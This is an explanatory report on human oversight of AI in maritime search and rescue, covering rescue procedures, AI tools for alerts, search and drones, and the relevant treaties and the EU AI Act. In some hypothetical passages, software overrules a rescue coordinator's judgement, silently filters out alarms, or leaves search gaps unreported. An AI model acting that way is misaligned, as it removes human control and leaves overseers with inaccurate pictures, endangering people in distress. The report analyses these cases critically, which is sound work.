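# Human Oversight of AI in Search and Rescue at Sea

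## How is a search and rescue at sea run, and where does AI come in?

Search and rescue (SAR) at sea means finding people in distress on the water and bringing them to a place of safety. Coastal states are responsible for it. Under the SAR Convention, a 1979 treaty, they agree on who covers which stretch of sea, and each state sets up one or more rescue coordination centres (RCCs), shore offices where trained staff listen for distress alerts around the clock and organise the response. The Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), a paper from the British public inquiry into a mass drowning in the English Channel in 2021, summarises the system. Britain divides the work among nine maritime centres, a sub-centre in London and a joint centre for sea and air, according to the UK government's *Strategic Overview of Search and Rescue in the United Kingdom*. Australia's region covers 52.8 million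 square kilometres, about a tenth of the earth's surface.

Rescue services are adopting or considering artificial intelligence (AI) to sort calls, plan searches, spot people in camera images and steer uncrewed craft. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. Who those people would be depends on who already makes each decision during a rescue, which rescue services set out in detailed rules.

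Their shared handbook is the IAMSAR Manual (International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual), which two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), publish together. According to the foreword to ICAO's *IAMSAR Manual* (2019), Volume I is for people who set up and manage a rescue service, Volume II for those who plan and coordinate operations, and Volume III for crews of rescue units, aircraft and ships. The agencies publish a new edition every three years, and IMO lists the 2025 edition as current. In *Amendments to the International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue (IAMSAR) Manual* (2026), the Isle of Man Ship Registry reminds operators that ships must carry Volume III on paper because crews need it during emergencies. Whitehead's *National Search and Rescue Manual* (2025) sets out similar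 procedures step by step for Australia.

### An overdue fishing boat

In an invented case, a twelve-metre fishing boat with a crew of three is due in harbour at six in the evening. At half past eight, the skipper's sister rings the RCC to say that the boat is not in and her brother's phone goes to voicemail.

The officer on watch asks for details that may help later, such as the boat's name and colours, the planned route, the radios and liferaft on board, and friends who might know more. But each question delays the search a little. Whitehead treats this conflict as part of the job. He says that if confirming a doubtful report would cause undue delay, the coordinator should act on it.

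The officer must also decide how serious the incident is. Rescue services put every incident into one of three emergency phases, and the phase largely determines what they do next. A boat two and a half hours late, with no sign of trouble, belongs in the *uncertainty phase*, for which Whitehead's key word is "doubt". The RCC names a SAR mission coordinator (SMC) to direct the response to this incident from start to end. The SMC begins with a communications search, calling the boat by every available means, ringing harbours where it might have put in, asking other vessels on the route, and trying to trace the crew's mobile phones. The SMC also plots the likely route, checks the weather along it and logs everything, but does not yet send out any rescue craft.

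Nobody has heard from the boat by ten o'clock, so the SMC moves the case to the *alert phase*, for which the key word is "apprehension". Rescue crews increase their readiness. The RCC sends an urgency broadcast and asks ships in the area to keep a sharp lookout. The SMC works out when the boat's fuel would run out, and may divert a passing vessel or aircraft to check the most likely locations.

At half past eleven a trawler skipper reports that he saw the boat at four, heading for a bank where the sea has since become rough. The SMC declares the *distress phase*, the grade for grave or imminent danger and a need for immediate assistance. The Cranston Inquiry explains that, under the SAR Convention, widespread and unsuccessful inquiries are enough for this if they point to probable distress, even if nobody has seen a sinking. Whitehead's more practical rule is that a case belongs in the distress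 phase once there is enough concern to justify a search. The RCC now sends craft, broadcasts the distress to shipping and plans the search.

The phases reflect what the RCC knows, which can lag well behind events. If the boat sank at five, its crew had been in the water or the raft for three and a half hours before anyone opened a file, and for six and a half before the first rescue craft left. A mayday call at five would have put the case in the distress phase at once. Whitehead writes that, in experience, injured people's chances of survival fall by as much as 80% in the first 24 hours, while those of the uninjured drop rapidly after three days. His figures are for search and rescue in general, and someone swimming in cold water has much less time.

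### Who gets there, and who stops looking

The SMC now needs a vessel or aircraft near the boat's last known position. The nearest lifeboat is three hours away, but a bulk carrier on passage is forty minutes away. The RCC calls the carrier's master, and the ship turns round. The law of the sea requires masters to help when doing so poses no serious danger to their ship or crew.

Wills (2026), in *SAR review*, writes that merchant ships respond to thousands of distress alerts a year, and that in many parts of the world they are the main rescuers and often the only ones. The reason is mostly distance. Helicopters have limited range and lifeboats take many hours to reach the open ocean, while merchant ships are already there. States also keep few craft for rescue alone. Whitehead notes that Australia borrows government, private and commercial craft from their ordinary work. Wills expects this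 dependence on merchant ships to grow as melting Arctic ice and shifting trade routes draw ships into waters with little rescue cover. His claim about merchant ships' current role fits the geography, but it has no published counts behind it yet. His article, written for the International Maritime Rescue Federation, an association of rescue organisations, previews a worldwide review due in January 2027.

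Merchant ships are awkward to use for rescues. Many seafarers tell the federation's reviewers that they are confident handling their ships but less confident about dealing with large numbers of survivors or following the procedures for working with a rescue coordination centre (RCC). Recovery gear also varies from ship to ship.

By one in the morning, the bulk carrier, a second ship and a search aircraft are searching the same area, so the SMC appoints an on-scene coordinator to organize them. The coordinator should be the most capable person available, judging by training, radios and how long their craft can stay. Here, it is the bulk carrier's master. The SMC remains in charge of the overall search, but the master may adjust the plan to the wind and sea, consulting the SMC when practicable and reporting any change.

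The master receives a search action plan from shore. Under IMO's *IAMSAR Manual* (2019), the planner chooses the craft, assesses the conditions, picks search patterns, divides the area into strips or boxes and arranges coordination on scene. Regular patterns cover the water more evenly than wandering, so searchers find more. If a shipmate had just seen a man go overboard, a craft would search along spokes through that spot, a pattern called a sector search. This boat's position is uncertain, so the craft sweep parallel tracks, each in its own part of the area.

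Searching by eye at night is futile unless the survivors have lights or flares, so the crews use searchlights, radar, infrared cameras and night-vision goggles. The amendments in force since January 2026 include a new appendix on such night searches from aircraft. When each crew finishes its part, it tells the SMC what it covered and how well it thinks it could see. The SMC then updates the map of where the boat may be and plans the next search.

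At twenty to eight, an observer in the aircraft spots an orange raft. A helicopter crew decides for itself that the sea allows a winch rescue and lifts two men aboard. The survivors tell the crew that the third man went overboard without a lifejacket. The SMC asks a doctor how long he could survive in water at that temperature. Under the Convention, a search continues, where practicable, until all reasonable hope has passed. The RCC normally decides when to stop, and it ends this search two days later. Its staff keep the charts and logs so that they can reopen the search if new information comes in.

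### Four uses of AI on the same night

A lot of RCC software only calculates, using formulas that people wrote down. For example, a program that works out how a raft drifts combines wind and current, and a planner could do a version of the same calculation by hand on the worksheets at the back of Whitehead's manual. Other systems learn from data. Their makers give them many examples, such as pictures of the sea with and without a swimmer, and adjust them until they can tell the two apart. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, so people have to test it because they can't check it by working through it on paper. Both kinds of software count as decision support as long as they calculate or recommend and a person decides.

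AI could play a part before the sister phones. Suppose the skipper got out one broken call at five and the officer on watch took it for static. Marine Link's *Swedish Maritime Administration Using AI in Search and Rescue* (2022) describes a system at the Gothenburg RCC that transcribed all traffic on the emergency channel within a second and marked words such as "Mayday" and "sinking". The officer could have launched the lifeboat hours earlier after seeing a marked word on the screen. SWZ Maritime called this a full-scale test, due to run until that autumn and then be evaluated. This is evidence that a watchroom tried the system, but not of how many calls the software caught or garbled.

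New Zealand has a current example of alert sorting. RNZ's *New Zealand's Maritime Operations Centre gets 'state-of-the-art' upgrade* (2026) reported in May that the centre, the first point of contact for distress in a region of about 30 million square kilometres, was nearly halfway through an upgrade that includes AI. Neil Livingston, chief executive of Kordia, the company that staffs the centre, described software that condenses hundreds or even thousands of alarms into the two or three that matter. The system is still being installed and has no results yet. Livingston did not specify whether the alarms are calls from boats or faults in the radio network. Hiding a call would be worse, since it may leave a crew in the water rather than a radio mast dead for an hour. An alarm filter also removes information from what operators see, whereas the Swedish software added to it, so operators still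 had the transcript on the screen when the software missed a keyword.

The SMC needs a search area by half past eleven, and the tools now used for this are calculation tools rather than systems that learn. Australia's national RCC offers other authorities what Whitehead calls "prediction and management tools" for searches at sea and in the air. Amendment text for the IAMSAR Manual from the Hong Kong Marine Department recommends that a rescue service use computers, its own or borrowed, to develop a search plan and access ship-tracking data. Wills lists predictive technologies and AI-supported decision tools among the things that could improve rescue, but names no RCC that plans searches with them.

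From one in the morning until the raft comes into view, the searchers' problem is seeing it. An infrared camera, which is not AI, shows warm patches, and the observer decides which of them is a man. A learned detector would mark that patch itself. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Feedback from the Field* presents an AI platform that merges data from drones, radars and cameras into one live display, on which watch staff can detect and track vessels and coordinate rescues. The description mentions suspicious vessels first, and a vessel is far easier to find than a head among waves. It lists the platform's benefits but doesn't show whether watch staff already rely on it in live rescues, so its status is somewhere between trial and service.

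The last use of AI is steering uncrewed craft. Under a remote pilot or its own software, one might have been over the bank while the lifeboat was still hours away. The Coast Guard's platform already takes in data from drones and autonomous systems, so people ashore can see more. Sending a craft that finds its own way to a casualty goes further. Here too Wills reports only the general trend that autonomous and remotely operated vessels are changing how ships operate, which suggests that the self-steering rescue craft is still a proposal. He does point out that rescue services must work out how to respond to incidents on ships with small crews or none, but he doesn't discuss the converse problem of how such ships would rescue others. A bulk carrier with nobody aboard could join a search, but it could hardly lift two exhausted men out of a raft, and that would be a serious loss in waters where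 merchant ships are the only rescuers.

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves, as when software proposes a search area and no craft sails until the SMC accepts it. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can intervene, as when a drone flies its tracks and a pilot ashore can take over. Both can apply to the same craft if the SMC approves the search area and the pilot only watches the flying. The alarm filter fits neither term well. The operator acts on the two or three alarms on the screen, but nobody approved the removal of the others, and nobody can intervene over a hidden alarm unless they can still open the full list.

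Letting a drone make even small decisions itself can alter the search. According to Whitehead, planners usually allow 85% of a craft's time on scene for searching and 15% for turns and investigating sightings. A drone that breaks off to inspect every pale patch that might be a face will soon use up that 15%. The far end of its area then goes unsearched, and unless someone reports the gap, the SMC plans the next search from a chart that shows the whole area as searched.

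## Who says people must stay central, and for what reasons?

European coast guards met in Cagliari, Sardinia, on 25 and 26 February 2025 to discuss these uses of AI. According to Riehle (2025), in *AI in Search and Rescue Operations*, their main conclusion was that any consideration of AI in rescue must keep the human element at its centre, and that "technology must always serve humanity". The hosts were Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, and the Italian Coast Guard, which then chaired the European Coast Guard Functions Forum (ECGFF), where national coast guards and EU agencies cooperate. More than 100 people came, from 22 member states, the European Commission, several EU agencies and the AI field. Riehle writes that the participants discussed the benefits and limits of new technology in crewed and uncrewed rescues, EU support for AI tools, and the use of EUROSUR, the EU's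 border surveillance network, to coordinate rescues of migrants across borders.

The published accounts of the Cagliari workshop are short. In Frontex's *Coast Guard Evolution* (2025), experts stress that people must remain at the heart of rescue operations, and the hosts promise to share expertise and cooperate more closely. The accounts don't specify which tasks must stay with a person or which official will apply the principle. The ECGFF's summary mentions AI, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and legal challenges but omits the principle. A fuller record may exist, since Frontex lists a document under the workshop's title in its public register. But a coast guard that wanted to follow the workshop's conclusion could not tell from the published accounts what to change in its watchroom.

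The two hosts have since worked together on equipment. By July 2026 they had flown two drones in the 50 to 100 kilogram range from the Italian patrol vessel Dattilo. Frontex calls this the first time in one of its pilot projects that drones of this class have flown as a fully integrated part of a vessel. The crew could use them for tasks ranging from monitoring traffic to search and rescue. Eunews reports that the drones' control stations were in the ship's operations room. An officer there can presumably question a sighting or redirect a drone more easily than an officer who hears about the sighting by radio. How much control the officer has still depends on what the software filters out before a picture reaches the room.

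Coast guards do not always make human oversight a priority when they discuss AI. In *Coast guard gathering in Rome*, Bueger describes back-to-back meetings of the Mediterranean, European and global coast guard forums, with more than 100 delegations. He noticed a strong emphasis on AI and uncrewed systems at all three, but he does not list human oversight among the key issues. He was one participant writing a brief summary, so delegates may well have discussed it.

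### The rescue federation's version

The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) began as an association for lifeboat services and has over 150 members in more than 50 countries. In August 2025, Margaret Mentz introduced a review of AI in search planning to the federation's readers. She wrote that AI could support faster and more effective responses, but that experts caution it must "assist, not replace" human judgement.

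Wills makes a related claim in his 2026 article on the federation's worldwide review of rescue services. He writes that technology can support competence but cannot replace it, and he counts seamanship, risk assessment and professional judgement as "fundamentally human skills". He reports that medical supplies and access to realistic training vary widely between organisations and regions, and that crews often handle complex rescues without the support they need. These findings are a good reason to train seafarers, but they are not evidence about what software can or cannot do. Wills also wants seafarers to help shape the future of rescue, because the people who carry out rescues often know best what works. This would make people central in another sense, by giving them a say in how systems are designed.

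The IMRF ran a survey in 2026 to find out what rescue services do with AI. It kept the survey open until 27 May and promised respondents confidentiality. The questionnaire, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Search and Rescue (SAR)*, asks respondents to rate their organisation's understanding of AI and to state whether they help decide on its use. The IMRF received over 60 responses from organisations but had published no results by July. In *Shaping the future of maritime SAR*, it promises a report that it says will be the first global benchmark of AI in the field, and a session on the findings at its conference in France in November 2026.

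Sixty organisations would be a respectable share of a sector this size, but services that have already tried AI may have been more willing to respond. Self-ratings are also weak evidence, because a service that knows little about AI can't easily judge its own knowledge. The report probably gives a fair picture of which tools respondents use and what limits their use of AI. Observation or trials would be needed to learn whether their staff can catch a system's mistakes.

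Figures do exist for commercial shipping. IIMS's *Research finds maritime professionals rejecting full AI adoption* summarises a survey of over 130 people by Thetius, a research firm, in partnership with Marcura, which sells services to shipping firms. Despite that headline, 82% were optimistic about AI and 81% were running pilot projects. While 37% had personally seen AI fail, only 11% had formal policies. If rescue services are like shipping companies, many are trying out AI with no written rule on when staff should distrust it, but that is a guess from a neighbouring industry, and the federation's own survey may correct it.

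The IMRF has also told its members about a proposal before the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee for performance standards on AI in marine equipment. IMRF's *Full IMO Paper* says the proposal seeks formal standards to ensure safety, reliability and human control. Its *IMO Briefing Paper* warns that such AI may affect both search and detection equipment on rescue craft and the shore systems of RCCs. Such a standard would go further than the Cagliari conclusion because a manufacturer's product could fail to meet it.

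### An overruled coordinator

People quote these statements as if they meant the same thing. Suppose that on the night the fishing boat was overdue, software had declared the distress phase at nine o'clock, over the SMC's objection, and sent the lifeboat two and a half hours earlier. Suppose also that over a year of such nights, false alarms included, the software saved more people than the coordinators would have.

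Technology that does this serves humanity, at least if that means saving lives. But it breaks the rule that AI must assist human judgement, because it replaced the SMC's judgement with its own output. The three fishermen remained at the heart of the operation but the SMC did not, so whether people stayed central depends on which people are meant. Riehle's version is looser still. It puts the human element at the centre of any *consideration* of AI, so a committee could meet that standard by discussing people and still buy the software.

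The reverse can also happen. The software recommends the distress phase at nine, the SMC rejects the advice, and the crew drowns, even though the AI assisted human judgement exactly as the IMRF asks. Anyone who holds both principles needs to decide which takes priority when they conflict, and neither Frontex nor the IMRF has done so in these statements.

Wills's wording also differs in that "cannot replace" is a prediction and "must not replace" is a rule. Good enough software would prove the prediction wrong. Someone could still defend the rule even if the software were better than any coordinator, but they would need a reason other than performance.

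The rule about assisting also doesn't specify how small a decision it covers. In *TEKEVER AR5 lifeboat showcased by EMSA* (sUAS News, 2024), the maker of a drone that dropped a lifeboat in an Italian Coast Guard exercise said that its AI calculates the best moment for release "without human intervention". The drone broke the rule if it covers every action, but if it covers the mission as a whole, a person who chose to send the drone may have satisfied it.

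Software can also undermine a search even when it only assists the crew. The IMRF reports that some aircraft systems do not follow the IAMSAR Manual's guidance closely enough when they generate search patterns, so crews may miss parts of the search area. The joint IMO and ICAO working group on rescue called this a major concern, and the federation offered to bring manufacturers and standards bodies together to fix it. The crew flies the pattern it is given, so keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can notice the gap.

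"Assist, not replace" is most defensible when read as a provisional rule. Rescue services want to save lives, and at present they often cannot tell during an incident whether the software or the SMC is right, so they leave the decision with the SMC. On that reading, the rule should change if the evidence changes. Other people would keep it regardless, because they think a decision about someone's life belongs with a person.

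### Would better AI weaken the reasons?

Neither Frontex nor the IMRF fully explains its reasons in these statements, so the reasons have to come from what practitioners write about their work. One reason is that incidents differ from anything in the records. Australia's *National Search and Rescue Manual* advises officers to use their initiative because their knowledge and experience can extend beyond what the manual covers. A system trained on past rescues may likewise meet a case unlike any of them. Wills gives reason to expect more such cases, as crews face large rescues of migrants, armed conflict and more severe weather.

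Unfamiliar cases are hard for people too, and the seafarers in Wills's review feel less confident about the complicated rescues that are becoming more common. But an SMC who has never handled a ferry fire can still reason from other knowledge or ring an engineer who knows the ship, while a detector trained only to find swimmers can do neither. The argument is therefore strong against narrow systems, but it would weaken as AI got better at unfamiliar problems. It might weaken slowly, because rare incidents offer few chances to test a system, and a rescue service could have one that handles them better than its staff for years before anyone could show it.

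Practitioners also point out that reports are partial or wrong. The skipper's sister knew only that he was late. Automatic alerts can be wrong too. A US paper for ICAO (2026) describes a tracking system for aircraft in distress that also sends false alerts, a fault that authorities, airlines, manufacturers and maintenance firms will have to fix together. An officer lacks unreported facts just as software does, but can seek them out by ringing the sister back or asking the harbour to check the berth. Software that only sorts incoming messages cannot do this, though software that makes calls could do some of it. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, also argues that AI could help staff recognise emergencies that they now miss.

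Some of the uncertainty may also shrink without AI. MundoMaritimo's *OMI y OACI finalizan actualización del Manual Internacional de Búsqueda y Salvamento* reports that the amendments drafted for the 2028 IAMSAR Manual include guidance for RCCs on distress beacons that can send and receive messages. With these, people ashore can ask a crew questions instead of guessing. Better AI and better beacons would therefore both weaken the case for keeping people central because information is bad, but the choice of whether to send a lifeboat crew into a gale on a report that may be false would remain.

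That choice puts rescuers' lives at risk, and many people think that only someone who understands the danger should make it. But the danger is also a reason to use machines. *Coast Guard Must Use Unmanned Aerial Systems and AI*, a U.S. Naval Institute opinion piece, argues that drones and AI can make rescue "a little less risky" for crews. If a drone finds the raft first, the helicopter can fly straight to it instead of searching for hours in bad weather. Better AI would therefore leave fewer decisions that put a rescuer's life at stake, and none when a service sends only a drone.

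The argument still holds for flights and launches that need a crew. Software might estimate the odds of a capsize better than any coxswain, but those odds don't determine how much danger a volunteer should accept to rescue a stranger. The volunteer has a fair claim to make that decision.

The demand that someone answer for the decision depends even less on how good the software is. A dead fisherman's family can ask the SMC why the lifeboat left so late, and an inquiry can call the SMC as a witness, but nobody can discipline a program or get an apology from it. The IMO took a similar view in the voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships it adopted in May 2026. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

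Under the code, the master answers for a ship whose technology may control its actions without human intervention, so a person can be responsible for a system without making each of its decisions. This reason therefore requires only that a rescue service have a named official, with records good enough to explain what happened and the power to stop the system. Without that power, the official would take the blame for a system they could not stop. If the software became reliably better than coordinators, the family might instead ask the SMC to justify overruling it.

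Survivors need human care, and better software would weaken this reason for keeping people central less than any other. Wills asks for better medical supplies on merchant ships and guidance for their crews on looking after vulnerable survivors. The amendments for 2028 add advice on the psychology of emergencies, which can harm both rescuers and the people they rescue. For refugees and migrants, care also includes where they go ashore. The UN's refugee agency and shipping bodies have revised their guide to such rescues. According to MarineLink's *IMO Releases Revised Rescue Guide*, it covers landing people where they are safe, including from refoulement, which means return to a place where they risk persecution. The refugee agency's figures show 1,953 people dead or missing in the Mediterranean in 2025.

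AI could translate for a frightened survivor or help a ship's officer follow a doctor's advice on hypothermia, but it would not get an exhausted man up the side of a bulk carrier or sit with him afterwards. This is a reason to have people on the ship, but it has almost no bearing on whether a person or software draws the search area. A crew could give the two fishermen from the raft all the care they needed even if software had planned the whole search.

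## What do the law and the rescue manuals require?

The Cagliari conclusion and the IMRF's "assist, not replace" are statements of principle and do not bind coast guards. Most of the rules that bind rescue services are older than the software, and they affect it indirectly, by setting out what states, rescue centres and ships' masters must do.

### Treaties written without AI in mind

The SAR Convention, the main treaty on rescue at sea, does not mention AI. Governments rewrote its detailed rules in 1998 and amended them again in 2004. By October 2022, 114 states had joined. The Convention binds those states but not the officer on watch directly, so each state has to put it into effect domestically. South Africa did this by attaching the Convention to its own rescue law, and the Government Gazette's *South African Maritime and Aeronautical Search and Rescue Act, 2002* (2014) reprints the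 amended text in full.

The Convention uses "shall" for rules that every state must apply uniformly and "should" for recommendations. The most important "shall" for human oversight requires every RCC to operate 24 hours a day, with trained personnel who have a working knowledge of English always present. An RCC that left its software in charge overnight, with an officer on call at home, would break this rule.

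But the Convention assigns decisions to the RCC, which it defines as "a unit", without specifying which ones those people must make themselves. The RCC must evaluate news of an emergency immediately and determine the phase, and it normally decides when to end a search. The SMC, who made most of the decisions on the night of the overdue fishing boat, does not appear in the Convention. If software in a fully staffed watchroom declared the distress phase on its own, a government lawyer could argue that the RCC had made the decision and that the state had complied. Another lawyer could reply that there is little point in requiring trained staff unless they make the decisions. The second interpretation is more natural for a text from 1979, but the wording doesn't rule out the first.

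The definitions of some other roles are stricter. An on-scene coordinator is "a person", so software can't hold the post. A search and rescue unit consists of trained personnel with suitable equipment, so an uncrewed drone can't be one. It can still be a search and rescue facility, which is any mobile resource that takes part.

Any post that receives a distress alert on behalf of an RCC must relay it immediately, and this duty limits what AI may filter out. A filter like the one New Zealand is installing may merge duplicates or hide a radio mast's fault report without breaching the duty. But if such a filter held back a real distress alert at a relay post, the post would be in breach, and the state would have to explain why it let software control which alerts reached the RCC.

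Governments could add a rule on AI fairly quickly for a treaty. A proposed amendment circulates for at least six months before the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it, and two thirds of the states present and voting must support it. For most of the detailed rules, including the one on staffing, states then have a year to object. If no more than a third object, the amendment takes effect six months later. A proposal made now could be in force around the end of 2028.

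### The master's duty and the master's judgement

The other main treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974. Its official English text is on the Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl, under the title *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974* (1974). SOLAS binds states, which must enforce it on ships that fly their flag. Most of its rules cover only ships on international voyages and leave out fishing vessels and cargo ships of less than 500 tons. But Chapter V, on navigation, covers all ships on all voyages, with exceptions such as warships, according to the British government publication *SOLAS V on Safety of Navigation*. The trawler skipper who saw the missing boat and the master of the bulk carrier therefore both have duties under Chapter V.

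Regulation 33 of that chapter contains the duty to assist. A master at sea who is able to help, and who learns from any source that people are in distress, must go to them with all speed. "Any source" includes an alert generated by software, just as it includes a flare. The regulation doesn't require a person to check the alert first.

A master may decide not to go, but must explain why. In the wording that World Sailing reproduces, a master who is unable to help, or who considers it "unreasonable or unnecessary" in the special circumstances, must enter the reason in the logbook and inform the rescue service. A rescue service could also ask an SMC who rejects a software recommendation to log the reason, since this takes a minute and the record would be valuable to an inquiry.

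Regulation 34-1 protects any decision that a master, using "professional judgement", considers necessary to keep people safe at sea and avoid harm to the marine environment. Neither the ship's owner, its charterer, its operating company "or any other person" may block or limit such a decision. The quoted phrases come from shipinspection.eu, a commercial site, and match the regulation as commonly published. The UK's Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions had already used the phrase "professional judgement" in *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, which put into British law a 1995 SOLAS rule that protected decisions about safe navigation. Regulation 34-1 covers safety of life in general, so it plainly extends to a rescue.

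This regulation is the closest that either SOLAS or the SAR Convention comes to a right to overrule a machine. It does not mention AI, and software is not a "person" who could break it. But a company that installed a steering system its master could not override would be using the system to restrict the master, which the regulation forbids. The regulation protects only masters, and neither treaty gives an SMC ashore an equivalent, although an SMC's decisions can affect every ship in the search.

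SOLAS also lets governments accept new technology without amending the treaty. Where the rules require a particular piece of equipment, a flag state may accept a different one if it is satisfied, "by trial thereof or otherwise", that the substitute is at least as effective. The state must then report the details to the IMO, which passes them on to other governments. An AI system could qualify in this way even if its user couldn't understand or correct it, because the test is about effectiveness.

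### How good must a rescue service be?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea states the duty to assist in more general terms. Galani (2025), in *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue*, explains that Article 98 requires flag states to make the masters of their ships help, and coastal states to promote an adequate and effective rescue service. Both are duties of due diligence. A state must take reasonable measures and make sure people carry them out, but a drowning doesn't by itself mean that the state has broken the law.

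Human rights courts and committees apply a similar standard. Galani cites the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to act on a real and immediate risk to life if they knew "or ought to have had knowledge" of it. The court accepts that officials can't save everyone. In *Safi v Greece*, a case about a migrant boat whose sinking killed 11 people, it considered how many people were crossing the Aegean when it judged the coast guard's choices.

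None of these rulings concerns software, but the standard is awkward for rescue services that use it, because buying a tool that detects more can increase what a state has to answer for. Suppose the watchroom's transcription system had flagged the skipper's broken call at five o'clock and nobody had looked at the screen. The state could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing.

Galani also quotes the principle that measures which meet the standard of due diligence today may later fall short. If an alert-sorting system were shown over several years to find distress calls that officers missed, a service that refused to use it might no longer be adequate. The law sets its standard by what protects life, and it would not excuse a worse service just because people ran all of it. A duty to use AI may still look far off, given how little evidence there is from live rescues.

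### What force do the manuals have?

The IAMSAR Manual is guidance, and nobody can prosecute an SMC for departing from it. But it has some legal weight, because the SAR Convention obliges states to follow the IMO's minimum standards and guidelines "as far as practicable". A government that disregarded the manual entirely would need a good reason. ABS, a company that surveys and certifies ships, notes in its *Brief* (2026) that inspectors can check whether a ship has the latest edition of Volume III aboard. The SOLAS rule behind this check requires the crew to carry the volume, but not to follow its advice.

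The 2025 edition has applied since 1 January 2026. The Isle of Man Ship Registry lists the edition's main changes, which include a section on rescue around offshore wind farms and more guidance on flight-tracking applications. AI is not on the list, but the registry doesn't claim the list is complete.

National manuals build on this one. The National Search and Rescue Committee's *United States National Search and Rescue Supplement* (2000) is for US federal agencies, military and civilian, that support civil rescue. Few of its procedures are mandatory. Its foreword calls search planning "both an art and a science" that depends heavily on the staff's creativity and experience. Because every case is different, staff must temper the guidance "with sound judgement", and they still need to use initiative.

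The foreword is about using a manual with judgement, and it does not mention AI. But the manual's abbreviations include CASP, for Computer-Assisted Search Planning, so rescue services were already planning searches with computers when it was written. If staff must not follow a manual mechanically, it would be odd to let them follow software that way. Still, a general appeal to judgement, in this manual or in Australia's, gives an officer no guidance on when to distrust a particular search area.

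### The next edition, and the meeting in Malmö

The joint working group of ICAO and the IMO prepares changes to the IAMSAR Manual. ICAO (2025) describes it as a body of up to 16 specialists, half from aviation and half from shipping, who serve as individual experts rather than government representatives. Observers from states and organisations also attend. The group works in three-year cycles, and the next editions after 2025 are those of 2028 and 2031. It sends its draft amendments to ICAO, which adopts them, and to the IMO, which approves them.

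The group spent its November 2025 meeting in Sydney on ideas and first drafts for the 2028 edition. According to the US paper for ICAO, the group has to finish the amendments by its next meeting, due in Malmö, Sweden, from 9 to 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, that meeting has not taken place, so nobody can yet report whether the group took up AI.

The preparations suggest that AI will not be a main topic. In June 2026 the IMO's sub-committee on navigation, communications and search and rescue approved a provisional agenda for Malmö and gave the group several tasks. InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communication and Search and Rescue, 13th Session* (2026), a report by an association of ship managers, mentions work on submarine rescue, ship security alerts, the list of ship reporting systems and the new two-way distress beacons, but no task on AI. AI could still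 come up in related work. In Sydney the experts worked on simplifying search planning "for manual and computer solutions", on the cybersecurity of rescue systems, and on a framework for guidance about uncrewed craft. A member could also submit a paper on AI.

If nothing on AI comes out of Malmö, the next opportunity is probably the 2031 edition. The 2025 edition took effect in January 2026, and if the next one follows the same pattern, officers could be without international guidance on AI tools until January 2032. The IMO can issue a separate circular before then, but someone would have to propose it.

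The advice from the same June meeting could serve as a small model for such guidance. Delegates discussed a satellite system that reports ships' positions, which the IMRF wants rescue services to use more. They supported the idea but stressed that the system complements other sources and that each RCC should decide how and when to use it. InterManager reports that governments were also encouraged to train operators and add the system to their checklists. Most of this advice would also make sense for alert-sorting software, but it would not be enough, because ranking one emergency above another is not simply right or wrong in the way a position report is.

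### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, governs AI directly and binds organisations as well as states. *Providers* develop an AI system and put it on the market, and *deployers* use it in their work. An RCC in Gothenburg or Rome would usually be a deployer and its supplier a provider. An RCC in Dover or Wellington is outside the Act, though a supplier that also sells to EU customers might build one product that meets the Act's requirements.

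The Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by people, to dispatch emergency first response services, or to set priorities in dispatching them. The examples given are police, firefighters and medical aid. Lifeboats and rescue helicopters aren't mentioned, but the list is open, and it would be hard to defend a reading that protected callers on land but not at sea.

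A listed use does not always make a system high-risk. Under Article 6, the provider that sells the system first judges whether the stricter rules for high-risk systems apply. It may conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system.

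Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

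Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A system that acts while an officer watches could comply if the officer can really intervene. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision. An officer with ten seconds to reverse a dispatch formally has the power to do so, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether ten seconds is enough to make the oversight "effective".

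Deployers have duties too, mainly under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An RCC should therefore not assign it to a junior officer who needs a superior's approval to overrule the software. Deployers must also monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents, suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous, and tell staff before introducing it in their workplace. Public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

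Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. That is short for a rescue service. The British inquiry into the 2021 Channel drowning was still publishing papers in 2025, and an RCC that had kept its logs for only six months would have had none to give it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls and dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Public authorities may have longer for high-risk systems they already had, because the Act as enacted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply. An RCC that buys an alert sorter this winter may therefore use it for years before Article 14 applies.

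### Which rescue tools would the Act cover?

The clearest case is a tool that listens to the emergency channel and grades each call by urgency, because it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, as point 5(d) describes. The Gothenburg system is harder to classify because it marked certain words but left the grading to the officer. Its provider could argue that this was only preparation for a human assessment. An opponent could answer that officers under pressure will look at the marked calls first, so the marking affects what they do.

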